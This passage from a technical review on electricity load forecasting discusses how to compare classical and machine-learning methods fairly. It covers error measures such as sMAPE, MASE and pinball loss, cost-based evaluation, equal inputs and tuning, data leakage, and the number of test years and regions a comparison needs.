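Larger systems are still far from this point. PV Tech's *Australia's NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (2025) reports that demand in Australia's National Electricity Market, which includes South Australia, fell to a then-record low of 9,666 MW on 4 October 2025. Monthly totals are also far from this point almost everywhere. Among medium-term forecasts, the problem will first affect those of weekly minimum load, which European rules require up to a year ahead.

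### Symmetric and scaled errors

The symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (200/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / (|yᵢ| + |ŷᵢ|)

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) ranges from 0 to 200%. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, an INSEAD working paper, recommended reporting results with both sMAPE and squared error. Researchers still use sMAPE for long horizons. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026) applies it to 52-week forecasts of 716 series and calls it balanced.

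Despite its name, symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) penalises a low forecast more than a high one with the same absolute error. If the load is 100 MW, forecasts of 50 and 150 MW both have an ordinary percentage error of 50%, but their symmetric errors are 66.7% and 40%. When the load is near zero, sMAPE stays finite but is not very informative, because every nonzero forecast of a zero load has an error of 200%.

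A simpler remedy is to divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the loads, which gives the weighted MAPE. A single half-hour with a load near zero then has little effect on the score. For one series, this is the MAE divided by the average load, so the best forecast is again the median.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which avoids percentages altogether. In its seasonal form, it divides the MAE by the average error that the seasonal naive forecast made in the training data:

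MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]

Here T is the number of training periods, m is the length of the season, and the sum runs from t = m + 1 to T. Suppose that in the training data for the worked SARIMA example, each month's load differed from that of the same month a year earlier by an average of 90 GWh. SARIMA's MAE of 36 GWh then gives a MASE of 0.40, and the seasonal naive forecast's MAE of 80 GWh gives 0.89. A value below 1 means that the method's average error was smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's average error in the training data.

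On a single series, MASE ranks methods in the same order as MAE because the denominator is the same for all of them. The denominator can change the ranking when a researcher averages over several series. Readers should check the lag m in the denominator before comparing MASE values from different papers, because some researchers scale by the change from the previous period even when the data are seasonal.

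### Averaging over regions of different sizes

*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) shows how much the scaling can matter. It compares its proposed GAM with four other methods for forecasting the hourly load of several utilities up to a day ahead. The table gives averages over the utilities.

| Method | MAE (MW) | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 78 | 4.21% | 0.58 |
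| XGBoost | 109 | 5.53% | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 114 | 5.76% | 0.61 |
| ARIMA | 156 | 7.35% | 0.77 |
| Seasonal naive | 190 | 9.46% | 1.00 |

The GAM's MAE is 28% lower than XGBoost's and its MAPE is 24% lower, but its MASE is only 2% lower. MAE is averaged in megawatts, so large utilities get the most weight. That doesn't seem to explain the gap between the MAE and MASE results, because MAPE, like MASE, adjusts for utility size.

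A better explanation is that a utility's MAPE is roughly its MASE multiplied by the seasonal naive forecast's percentage error. Average MAPE therefore gives more weight to utilities whose load is hard to predict from the past, and the GAM's advantage must be concentrated among them. For utilities with regular load, XGBoost was probably as good or better. A company operating across all the utilities would reasonably prefer the GAM, but a single utility with regular load would learn little from the averages.

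Regional forecasts that have to add up to a national total raise another problem, because only means are sure to add up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two independent, strongly skewed series that each have a mean of 2. The forecast that minimizes MAPE is 0.69 for each series, or 1.39 together, but the forecast that minimizes MAPE for their total is 2.67. An operator who adds up regional forecasts tuned for MAPE can therefore get a total that is too low even for minimizing MAPE.

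### Peaks and their timing

An average error can hide large errors in the few hours or weeks that matter most. *Systematic Review of Electricity Demand Forecast Using ANN-Based Machine Learning Algorithms* criticizes studies that rely on MAPE for this reason, noting that the largest error can matter more than the average when, for example, a power station decides how much fuel to stock.

Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, measured forecast errors in high-demand periods separately. They forecast load a day ahead for postal areas in Switzerland and for substations and low-voltage feeders, the cables that supply a street or a few buildings, in Britain. On the 485 feeders, using the average load at the same time of day over the previous seven days as the forecast gave an overall MAPE of 20.6%, compared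 with 22.8% for the pretrained model Chronos-2. In high-demand periods, Chronos-2 had the lower MAPE, at 16.1% compared with 22.8% for the seven-day average.

Part of this reversal arises because Chattopadhyay and colleagues used Chronos-2's 0.70 quantile for feeders instead of its median. Deliberately forecasting high helps at peaks but raises the MAPE at other times. They made no such adjustment to the seven-day average.

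Defining peaks by the actual load also favours high forecasts. Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted a half-hour as high demand if the actual load reached 80% of a recent near-maximum. In the three-load example, always forecasting 150 MW would score perfectly if only the occasions when the load turned out to be 150 MW were counted. It is fairer to choose peak periods in advance, such as winter weekdays from 5 to 8 p.m., or to score a quantile forecast over all hours.

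MAE can penalize a forecast more for mistiming a peak than for missing it entirely. Suppose load is 100 MW all evening except for a peak of 150 MW at 6 p.m. One forecast has a peak of the right height but at 7 p.m., and another is flat at 100 MW. The first is wrong by 50 MW at both 6 and 7 p.m., and the second only at 6 p.m. The first therefore has twice the MAE, although it would be more useful for deciding how much capacity to have ready. Forecasters call this the double penalty.

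The double penalty is unavoidable months ahead, because nobody knows when next winter's cold spell will come. A forecast with a realistic cold spell in the wrong week will usually have a larger error than a smooth curve with no cold spell. Hourly or daily errors therefore favour methods that produce smooth forecasts. If the forecast is for planning capacity, researchers should score the highest load of the month or season separately and ignore its date.

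### Pinball loss and the cost of running short

Many decisions need a forecast that is deliberately high or low. The measure for such forecasts is the pinball loss, which earlier sections met as a training loss and a competition score. For the quantile τ, it is

τ (y − ŷ) if the forecast ŷ is at or below the actual value y

(1 − τ)(ŷ − y) if the forecast is above it

With τ = 0.5, this loss is half the absolute error. With τ = 0.75, a shortfall counts three times as much as an excess of the same size. In the three-load example, the average loss is then 37.5 for a forecast of 50 MW, 16.7 for 100 MW and 12.5 for 150 MW, so the best forecast is the highest load rather than the lowest, which MAPE favoured.

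The costs of the two kinds of error determine the right quantile. If each megawatt-hour of shortfall costs Cᵤ and each megawatt-hour of excess costs Cₒ, the cheapest forecast on average is the quantile

τ = Cᵤ / (Cᵤ + Cₒ)

Hong and Lee (2026) apply this formula to California in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*. (This is Sunki Hong, not the organiser of the GEFCom competitions.) They found that market prices alone can imply a quantile below 0.5, because average prices don't fully reflect the cost of a blackout. They therefore add an explicit reliability premium, which at least makes the operator's attitude to risk visible.

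They also measured how much extra capacity, as a percentage of the forecast, each model would have needed in reserve to cover demand in 99.5% of hours. Two of their networks had almost the same day-ahead MAPE, 3.86% and 3.84%, but needed reserves of 12.8% and 17.5%. One reason is that the first network's forecasts were 508 MW too high on average and the second's were 326 MW too low.

A low reserve requirement can be misleading too. Retraining another network on pinball losses for several quantiles reduced its reserve requirement from 28.7% to 13.8%, but raised its average forecast from 109 MW to 1,862 MW above the actual load. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety". The operator would still pay for the capacity, but as part of the schedule instead of as reserve. Researchers who report reserves or peak errors should also report the average bias.

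### The case for MAPE

MAPE is easy to understand and familiar. Maneshni uses it because it is simple and normalised, and a manager can understand "4% off on average" without knowing the size of the grid. In three surveys of businesses that Gneiting lists, from 1995, 2006 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage errors.

The choice of measure may also affect rankings less than the theory implies. In a large empirical study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small discrepancies between common measures, especially those of the same type. But the study compared average ranks, which can stay similar even when ranks on individual series change a lot. In the European monthly data, ARIMA had a lower median percentage error than ETS but a higher mean percentage error.

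For national or state load that stays far from zero, MAPE is adequate as a main measure because the bias it encourages is a fraction of a percent. However, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reports that papers at leading machine-learning conferences use MAPE on clearly unsuitable data because researchers consider it a generic measure for time series.

### Ranking methods by cost

A few studies have calculated what forecast errors would cost. *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (Zhang, Wang and Hug, 2021) simulated a small grid with six generators and three batteries, using load data from the 2012 competition. An optimiser scheduled the generators a day ahead from the forecast and corrected the schedule at extra cost once the actual load was known. A linear regression and a neural network were trained first on squared error and then on the simulated cost of errors at each hour.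 The last column shows how much higher the operating cost was than with a perfect forecast.

| Model | Trained on | MAPE | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Squared error | 5.77% | 24.0% |
| Linear regression | Hourly cost | 5.89% | 21.6% |
| Neural network | Squared error | 5.36% | 22.3% |
| Neural network | Hourly cost | 5.49% | 19.2% |

Training on cost raised the MAPE of both models but made both cheaper to use. The regression trained on cost was also cheaper than the network trained on squared error, although its MAPE was half a percentage point higher, so the choice between those two depends on the measure. When both models were trained on the same loss function, the network had the lower MAPE and the lower cost.

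The size of the savings is less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained the models and calculated the final costs on the same simulated grid, so the cost structure used in training matched the one used in evaluation more closely than it would in practice.

*A Comparative Study of Traditional Statistical Models and Deep Learning*, a student thesis on Swiss load, used actual balancing prices instead. Swiss companies pay a penalty whenever their customers' consumption differs from the forecast. A company that bought too little paid an average of 237 euros per megawatt-hour, while one with a surplus received only 68 euros. The table shows one year of day-ahead results for models that were not retrained, with costs relative to SARIMA with regressors.

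| Model | MAPE | Balancing cost (SARIMA = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 3.01% | 101 |
| Deep neural network | 3.20% | 91 |
| N-BEATS with covariates | 3.72% | 105 |
| SARIMA with regressors | 3.89% | 100 |

SARIMA had the highest MAPE of the four models, but using its forecasts cost the company less than using N-BEATS's and about the same as using LightGBM's. The thesis attributes this to bias. SARIMA's over- and underestimates nearly cancelled out at each hour, whereas N-BEATS's evening forecasts were too low on average, which left the company short of electricity.

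This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the costs exclude holidays while the MAPEs include them. SARIMA did badly around the spring holidays, so excluding them probably helped it in the cost comparison. Showing that the change of measure alone reversed the order would require MAPEs that also exclude holidays.

### Choosing the measure before the test

*What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) recommends starting with the decision, then choosing the quantity it needs, the error measure and finally the model. For load forecasts weeks to a year ahead, that leads to choices like these.

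| Decision | What to forecast | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeting energy and revenue | Mean | RMSE |
| Buying energy when shortfall and excess cost the same | Median | MAE |
| Buying energy when a shortfall costs three times as much | 0.75 quantile | Pinball loss, τ = 0.75 |
| Securing capacity for the winter peak | High quantile of the season's maximum | Pinball loss on the maximum |

According to Gneiting, a comparison is meaningful only if forecasters know in advance either which error measure will be used or which quantity they should forecast. This condition suggests five rules for comparing SARIMA with machine learning.

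1. Name one main measure before anyone sees the test results.
2. Make every method aim at the same quantity, either by training it on a suitable loss or by converting its forecasts afterwards.
3. If there are several regions, decide how much each one counts. Errors in megawatts suit a company that pays for the total, and MASE suits a comparison in which every region should matter about equally.
4. Fix the treatment of zeros, holidays and faulty readings, and use the same periods for every measure. Define peak periods by the calendar or the clock.
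5. Report the average bias and the largest error next to the main measure. If a second measure reverses the ranking, report that too, but keep the original choice of winner.

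## Equal information, equal tuning and no leakage

Even with a suitable error measure, one method can win because it had better inputs, more careful tuning or information from the test period. Researchers also often confuse the question of which method makes better use of the same inputs with the question of which complete system, including the method's data and preparation, forecasts better. A utility choosing a forecasting tool mainly needs an answer to the second question.

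### A two-by-two design

To separate the two questions, a researcher can build each method twice, with and without weather data, and record four errors.

| | Without weather | With weather |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | C₀ | C₁ |
| Machine learning | M₀ | M₁ |

The differences C₀ − M₀ and C₁ − M₁ compare the methods on equal inputs. C₀ − C₁ and M₀ − M₁ measure how much each method gains from weather data. To compare complete systems, the researcher uses validation data to pick the better version of each method, then compares those two on the test data.

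Comparing C₁ with M₀, as the Australian study probably did, mixes the effects of method and weather:

C₁ − M₀ = (C₁ − C₀) + (C₀ − M₀)

Bashiri Behmiri, Fezzi and Ravazzolo (2023), in *Incorporating air temperature into mid-term electricity load forecasting models*, published errors for all four cells. They forecast Italy's average load on each day of 2018 and 2019 with regressions and small neural networks. The table gives the lowest RMSE in each cell, in gigawatts, for forecasts one month ahead using the temperatures that later occurred.

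| | Without temperature | With observed temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.42 | 2.13 |
| Neural network | 2.23 | 2.08 |

With equal inputs, the network was more accurate than the regression, by 8% without temperature data and 2% with it. But the regression with temperature data had a lower error than the network without it, by 0.10 GW. Anyone who compared only those two models would have concluded that regression was the better method. Temperature data had lowered the regression's error by 0.29 GW, which was more than the 0.19 GW gap between the methods when neither used it.

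### Where future weather comes from

The "with weather" column can mean several things, because a forecaster can supply future weather in at least four ways.

| Source of future weather | Suitable use |
|---|---|
| Observed values | Measuring model error at any horizon, never practical accuracy |
| Archived weather forecasts | Horizons up to about two weeks, sometimes a month |
| Climatological averages | Expected load beyond about two weeks |
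| Simulated past weather years | Average load, peaks and quantiles from weeks to a year ahead |

Archived weather forecasts must have been issued no later than the forecast origin. Weather forecasts are less valuable more than two weeks ahead, but *Beyond skill scores* (2020), a study of French energy demand a month ahead, found that temperature forecasts at that range could still save money under some conditions. The savings were generally larger in winter than over the full year.

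Climatological averages are always available, but they can make the load forecast too low, as with the quadratic curves in the Australian model. In the Italian data, load is lowest at about 60 °F (15.5 °C). In one of Bashiri Behmiri and colleagues' regressions, load rises by 0.15 GW for each degree Fahrenheit below that point and by 0.41 GW for each degree above it. Suppose the average for a date is 60 °F but the actual temperature is equally likely to be 56 or 64 °F. Load will then be 0.6 or 1.64 GW above its minimum, or 1.12 GW on average, so a forecast based on 60 °F, which puts load at the minimum, will be about 3% too low on average. The error is much smaller in midwinter and midsummer, when temperatures rarely cross 60 °F.

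Simulations based on past weather years, such as ERCOT's scenarios, avoid this problem, and the forecaster can calculate a quantile of the resulting loads as well as their average. In a historical test, both the averages and the simulations must use only years before the forecast origin.

Calendar inputs don't require this choice. The textbook section *5.6 Forecasting with regression* notes that ex ante and ex post forecasts are identical when the only inputs are holidays, seasons and time trends.

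### The Italian test with predicted temperatures

Bashiri Behmiri and colleagues also replaced the observed temperatures with two simple predictions. One, used for forecasts up to a week ahead, repeated the temperature from the day the forecast was made. The other, used at every horizon, averaged the temperatures on the same date in the previous five years. Repeating the latest temperature was more accurate up to three days ahead, and the five-year average was more accurate after that.

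Their data cover 2016 to 2019, with temperature averaged over Rome and Milan. They moved the forecast origin forward one day at a time and estimated every model on one year of data. The table gives the lowest RMSE, in gigawatts, with no temperature data, with observed temperature and with the better of the two predictions.

| Horizon | Regression: none / observed / predicted | Network: none / observed / predicted |
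|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.38 / 1.23 / 1.24 | 1.34 / 1.15 / 1.16 |
| Seven days | 2.31 / 2.05 / 2.26 | 2.10 / 1.96 / 2.01 |
| One month | 2.42 / 2.13 / 2.37 | 2.23 / 2.08 / 2.27 |
| Three months | 2.43 / 2.18 / 2.40 | 2.22 / 2.09 / 2.31 |
| Six months | 2.45 / 2.22 / 2.41 | 2.22 / 2.17 / 2.35 |

One day ahead, predicted temperature was almost as useful as observed temperature. One month ahead, the regression's gain from temperature shrank from 12% to 2%, and the network did 2% worse with predicted temperature than with none. The gains from predicted temperature were clearly significant only up to four days ahead for the regression and three for the network. The regression also lost its apparent advantage over the network, with an error of 2.37 GW using predicted temperature, compared with 2.23 GW for the network using no temperature data.

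Bashiri Behmiri and colleagues recommend including forecast temperature at every horizon, especially in regressions. Their results beyond a week barely support this for the networks. The evidence against it is also weak, since predicted temperature lowered the network's MAPE one month ahead from 4.90% to 4.64%. For northern Italy alone, even observed temperature raised the network's one-month RMSE, from 1.56 to 1.64 GW. One year of data may be too little for a network to learn both the seasons and the effect of temperature.

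The gain for regression is smaller than the 8% gain that the year-ahead GAM got from normal temperatures across 24 European countries. One likely reason is that Italy heats largely with gas, so cold weather has less effect on its electricity load. All the Italian errors are slightly too low, because each is the lowest among several models on the test years themselves.

### Equal tuning

Tuning includes choosing the inputs and the length of the training history, as well as a model's own settings. Researchers should make these choices for all methods on the same validation data, at the same forecast horizon as the test. The Akaike criterion is useful for shortlisting SARIMA models, but it measures fit one step ahead and cannot compare models with different orders of differencing. For year-ahead forecasts, the validation data should cover at least a full year. With five years of data and one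 test year, this leaves at most three years for training.

The length of the training history alone can change which model is most accurate. Bashiri Behmiri and colleagues repeated their test with an expanding window, which keeps all the data since January 2016 instead of only one year. These are the RMSEs for forecasts one month ahead.

| Temperature input | One-year window: regression / network | Expanding window: regression / network |
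|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 / 2.23 | 2.51 / 2.43 |
| Observed | 2.13 / 2.08 | 2.25 / 2.32 |
| Predicted | 2.37 / 2.27 | 2.52 / 2.64 |

With the one-year window, the network had lower errors than the regression in every comparison, but with the expanding window, the regression had lower errors in both comparisons that included temperature. All six errors were lower with the one-year window, so anyone choosing the window on a validation year would probably have picked that one for both methods, and the network would still have been more accurate.

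Researchers should also say how long they searched for good settings. Comparing methods after the same number of trials is simple, but it favours models with few possible settings. A SARIMA search with p and q up to 3, P and Q up to 2, and d and D up to 1 has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 candidates, so 576 trials cover the whole grid but only a tiny part of the possible settings of a large network. Equal computing time favours methods that train quickly. A practical solution is to report the best validation error after, say, 10, 50 and 250 trials, so readers can see whether a method was still improving when the search stopped.

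Methods with random starting weights need repeated runs. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained an LSTM to forecast daily temperatures and repeated each setup without fixing the random starting weights. In one setup the RMSE ranged from 1.51 to 1.69 with a mean of 1.65, so reporting only the best run would have made the error look 8% lower than average. Averaging the forecasts of many runs is legitimate, as N-BEATS does with 64 networks, but the comparison should then treat the average as the method and count the computation for all the runs.

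Repeated runs also show when a lead is small compared with the variation between runs. In *VMDNet*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared their network with six others on hourly demand in Poland, New England and New South Wales. For Poland, at a horizon of 192 hours (eight days), its mean squared error over five runs was 0.217, against 0.222 for TimesNet. The standard deviations were 0.015 and 0.035, far larger than the gap.

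Refitting schedules should match as well. If a researcher re-estimates SARIMA every month but trains the network once, SARIMA benefits from newer data. If retraining the network every month is impractical, the researcher can report that as a drawback of the system, but should add a comparison in which neither method is refitted.

### Strong classical rivals and a naive floor

Almost any neural network looks good when compared with a weak classical model. One of the Italian models is an ARMA(1,1), which predicts load from the previous load and the previous forecast error and doesn't include the weekday or the season. Its RMSE one month ahead is 4.83 GW, about the same as the standard deviation of the load, so it does little better than always forecasting the average. The best network that doesn't use temperature has an error 54% lower than this model's, but only 8% lower than that of a regression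 on weekdays, months and holidays.

For weekly or daily data, a good classical rival usually needs Fourier terms, which describe the yearly pattern with a few smooth waves:

yₜ = β₀ + Σₖ [aₖ sin(2πkt/m) + bₖ cos(2πkt/m)] + ηₜ, for k = 1 to K

Here m is the number of observations in a season and ηₜ follows an ARIMA process. According to *9.5 Dynamic harmonic regression*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, seasonal ARIMA and ETS are designed for short seasons, such as the 12 observations in a year of monthly data. An ETS model for weekly data would have to estimate about 51 starting values for the season, whereas Fourier terms with K = 3 need only six coefficients. Fourier terms can also use the true length of the year, 52.18 weeks, while a seasonal difference has to round it to 52. For hourly load, the analyst can add separate sets of Fourier terms for the day, the week and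 the year.

The number of waves is another setting to tune. OTexts' *12.1 Complex seasonality* warns that the Akaike criterion tends to choose too many when the season is long. The waves keep the same shape from year to year. If the pattern changes, *12.1 Weekly, daily and sub-daily data* recommends TBATS, a smoothing model whose waves can drift, or the ARIMA version when useful covariates are available. Neither handles Easter or Ramadan on its own, because their dates change each year, so a fair classical model also needs variables for such holidays.

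A simple average of two classical forecasts is another easily computed benchmark. If two unbiased forecasts have errors of equal variance s² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance s²(1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.8, averaging lowers the RMSE by about 5%. Researchers who average the forecasts of many neural networks should average classical forecasts too.

A method that can't beat the seasonal naive forecast isn't worth using, however well it ranks against other methods. For daily load a year ahead, the naive forecast should repeat the load from 364 days earlier, so that Mondays line up with Mondays. The average of several past years is harder to beat; one such forecast came third in the EUNITE competition.

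### Ordinary leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's training, tuning or data preparation uses information from the test period. The simplest example is a random split of the data. The model may train on the load at 2 and 4 p.m. and then be tested on 3 p.m. of the same day. Estimating the load from the hours on either side is much easier than forecasting it.

Albelali and Ahmed's results suggest how large this effect is. After 50 rounds of training, their LSTM had an average RMSE of 1.63 with a random split and 1.78 when tested on the last fifth of the series. Having different days in the two test sets may explain some of that 8% difference.

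They also measured the effect of a subtler error, cutting the series into overlapping training pairs before splitting it. Some pairs then straddle the boundary and carry test values into training. In simple splits, this usually changed the RMSE by less than 5%. In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, it lowered the RMSE by up to 20.5%. Even without this error, ten-fold cross-validation trains on data from after most of the test periods, so it should not replace rolling-origin evaluation.

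Scaling can also leak information from the test data. Suppose load peaked at 10,000 MW in the training years and at 11,000 MW in the test year, and a network's output can't exceed 1. If the researcher divides all the data by 11,000, the network can forecast loads up to the new peak. Without the test data, the researcher would have divided by 10,000, and the network could not have forecast a load above 10,000 MW.

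Choosing settings on the test set also leaks information, as happened with the number of training repetitions in the Turkish study. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes two other forms of leakage. In a global model, one series can contain information about another's future, as can happen when the pretraining data include neighbouring countries. Using the wrong horizon also leaks information, for example when a supposed twelve-month forecast uses each month's actual load to predict the next month's.

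Pretrained models carry the extra risk of contamination, although Kaljevic and colleagues found none of their three load datasets in the disclosed pretraining data.

### Decomposing the series before splitting it

Many hybrid methods use wavelets or related techniques to decompose a series into smooth and rough components, then forecast each component. Decomposing the whole series before splitting it into training and test sets leaks information from the test period, because each smoothed value depends partly on later values.

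A three-month moving average shows how. Suppose load is 4,900 GWh in May, 5,000 in June and 5,700 in July. The smoothed value for June is the average of the three, 5,200. A model that receives the loads for May and June and the smoothed value for June can calculate July exactly:

3 × 5,200 − 4,900 − 5,000 = 5,700

Wavelets use more complicated weights, but the principle is the same. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves this for one common wavelet method.

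Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured how much this lowers reported errors. They trained LSTMs to predict the next value of six natural series, such as wave height, wind speed and temperature, and tested three decomposition techniques. Decomposing the whole series cut the error by as much as 91.4% compared with a plain LSTM. When they decomposed only the data available before each forecast, all three techniques did slightly worse than the plain LSTM on all six series, so the entire apparent gain came from leakage.

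None of these series is electricity load, and the forecasts were only one step ahead. The most rapidly changing component leaked the most, and it mainly helps predict the near future, so the effect on forecasts several months ahead may be smaller. But decomposing the full data first is common. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 publications from various fields that do so, and Feng and colleagues call the practice prevalent in their paper on electricity demand. A very low error from a decomposition hybrid is therefore suspect unless the paper explains how it avoided the leakage.

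Decomposing the training and test periods separately still leaks information, as Feng and colleagues point out, because early values in the decomposed test period depend on later ones. Decomposing each input window by itself avoids this. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a study of short-term load, does this with a rolling window and passes only the latest values of each component to the forecasting model.

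Careful decomposition may still help a little. In Feng and colleagues' test on Polish demand two weeks ahead, removing the decomposition raised the mean squared error by 7.8%, which is about 4% in RMSE. However, the gain depended on processing the components in separate branches of the network. When they merged those branches, the error was higher than with no decomposition.

Leakage probably favours machine learning more often than classical methods. Analysts usually fit SARIMA to the original series in time order, which leaves few steps where later data could enter, while a neural network needs scaling, training pairs and often other preparation. Flexible models are also better at exploiting weak signals in leaked data. But SARIMA also gains an unfair advantage if the analyst removes the seasonal pattern using averages that include the test year.

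Leaks are hard to spot in rolling-origin tests because data are supposed to move from the test set to the training set as the origin advances. A simple check is to replace every load value after one origin with arbitrary numbers and rerun the whole procedure with the same random seed. If the forecast from that origin changes, the procedure is using load data from after the origin.

### Methods built to use more data

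Giving every model the same inputs may seem unfair to machine learning. Boosted trees can sort through a hundred covariates, while a SARIMA model is designed for a few regressors. Restricting N-BEATS to 60 months of data from one country would remove what made it work.

This is a good objection when the question is which system to use. If data from other countries are public and a network can use them, its users should get the benefit. Classical models should be equally free to use holiday variables, for example, or an analyst's knowledge that a large factory is about to close. Each method should also be free to drop an input that doesn't help it, as predicted temperature may not have helped the Italian network.

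The objection is weaker when the question is why one system performed better. Without a comparison on equal inputs, nobody can tell whether the network or the data made the difference, and a utility might replace its SARIMA model when adding one regressor would have been enough. For a global model, the researcher can also train the same network on one country at a time to see how much the other countries' data contribute.

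Models can have equal information even if they receive it in different formats. For example, a recurrent network can take the load history as a sequence while boosted trees take it as a table.

### Rules for inputs and tuning

1. Say whether the comparison is between methods or complete systems, and list every input with the date on which it became available.
2. If any method uses weather, run all of them with and without it.
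3. Supply future weather in a way that suits the horizon, and report results with observed weather separately.
4. Choose settings, inputs and the length of the training history on the same validation data, covering a full year for year-ahead forecasts.
5. State the search budget for each method, and give the mean and spread over at least five runs of any method with random starts.
6. Refit all methods on the same dates.
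7. Include the seasonal naive forecast, a regression with Fourier and holiday terms, and an average of classical forecasts.
8. Repeat all scaling, smoothing and decomposition at each forecast origin, using only earlier data.

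## How many regions, years and forecast dates a comparison needs

Even when two methods have equal inputs and tuning, the better one can lose because the test year happened to suit the other. Repeating the comparison in other years and regions reduces this risk. The number of repeats needed depends on how independent they are, and a load forecasting test can contain thousands of forecast errors but very few independent repeats.

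### What 52 weekly errors have in common

A one-year test like the Australian one gives each method 52 weekly errors, but one fitted model produced all of them, and they share one year's weather and economy. A year that suits one method, as 2014 may have suited N-BEATS's lean towards low forecasts, helps it in many weeks at once. Write the difference between two methods' percentage errors in week w of year t as

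d(t, w) = δ + a(t) + e(t, w)

where δ is the long-run advantage of one method, a(t) is whatever favoured one of them throughout year t, and e(t, w) is the luck of a single week. If a has variance A, e has variance E and the weekly luck is independent, the average difference over n years has variance

A/n + E/(52n)

Finer data can shrink only the second term. Suppose a has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and e one of 2.4. The average over one year has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 5.76/52) = 0.60 points. A researcher who treats the 52 differences as independent gets √(5.76/52) = 0.33 points, because a is the same in every week of the year and so adds nothing to the variation between weeks.

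Errors in neighbouring weeks also tend to be similar. The effective sample size is the number of independent values that would give an equally precise average. If each value has correlation ρ with the one before it and the correlation fades steadily with distance, the effective size of a sample of N values is approximately N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), a standard formula that *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses. With ρ = 0.5, 52 weekly errors are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.8, to about 6. Even these figures are too high for a one-year test, because the effect of a(t) doesn't fade within the year.

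The number of forecasts overstates the amount of independent evidence even more when a new forecast starts every hour. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) tested two pretrained models on eight hourly load series from 48,006 forecast origins. A complete test window lasts six weeks and contains 840 origins, one per hour. Consecutive week-ahead forecasts share 167 of their 168 hours, so ChandraMohan counts only about five independent week-long blocks per window.

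### The odds of naming the wrong winner

The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose one method's true advantage is 0.2 points of MAPE, and the difference measured in a single year varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the yearly differences are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the worse method wins over n years is

P = Φ(−0.2√n / 0.6)

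where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Test years | Chance of naming the wrong winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 25 | 5% |

Reducing the risk to 5% takes (1.645 × 0.6/0.2)² = 24.4 years, which rounds up to 25. The number of years needed falls with the square of the true lead, so a lead of 0.4 points would need only seven years, and a lead of 1 point would show in a single year about 95% of the time. One year can therefore be enough to reject a bad method, but not to rank good ones that differ by a few tenths of a point. A one-year study can't estimate the year-to-year variation, so its readers can't tell which of these cases applies.

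### Why 35 countries may count as three

Adding regions helps less than adding years if a single cold winter affects them all. Suppose the difference between two methods has variance σ² in each of N regions and correlation ρ between any two of them. The average over the regions then has variance σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. Independent regions would give σ²/N, so the effective number of regions is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

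With ρ = 0.3, 35 countries are equivalent to 35/11.2, or about three, independent ones. Adding more similar countries can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. Regions on different continents should be less correlated. The table continues the example, assuming a standard deviation of 0.6 points in each region and the same true advantage everywhere.

| Regions | Correlation | Count as | Years needed for a 5% risk |
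|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 25 |
| 35 neighbours | 0.3 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 8 distant regions | 0.05 | 5.9 | 5 |

Eight distant regions therefore give a more reliable comparison than 35 neighbouring ones. Under these assumptions, if models were compared on one year of data from the 35 neighbours, as in the 2014-only studies, the wrong model would come out best 28% of the time.

The relevant correlation is between countries' differences in error, not between their loads. Two countries' loads can rise and fall together while the error gap between SARIMA and a neural network varies independently in each. Estimating this correlation takes several years of results. Readers should also check which formula a paper uses. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, derives the formula above but notes that another common measure uses ρ² instead of ρ, which would count the 35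 countries as 8.6 independent ones.

### Moving the forecast origin

Rolling-origin evaluation makes the most of the years available. For example, a utility might have monthly load data from January 2016 to December 2025 and want forecasts up to twelve months ahead.

1. Set the shortest acceptable training history, for example five years, which puts the first origin at the end of December 2020.
2. Choose settings and fit every method using only data up to the origin.
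3. Forecast January to December 2021, and store each forecast with its origin and horizon.
4. Move the origin to the end of January 2021, add that month's load to the data, refit the methods and forecast February 2021 to January 2022.
5. Continue to the end of December 2024, the last origin with twelve months of outcomes.
6. Check that every method has forecasts for the same pairs of origin and target month, then calculate errors by horizon and by year.

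This gives 49 origins and 588 forecasts per method, compared with one origin and 12 forecasts in a fixed-origin test of 2025. But the 588 forecasts cover only 60 different months and five winters. Monthly origins still help because the result then doesn't depend on a single unlucky starting date, such as one in spring 2020. Weekly or daily origins would add very little to a year-ahead comparison.

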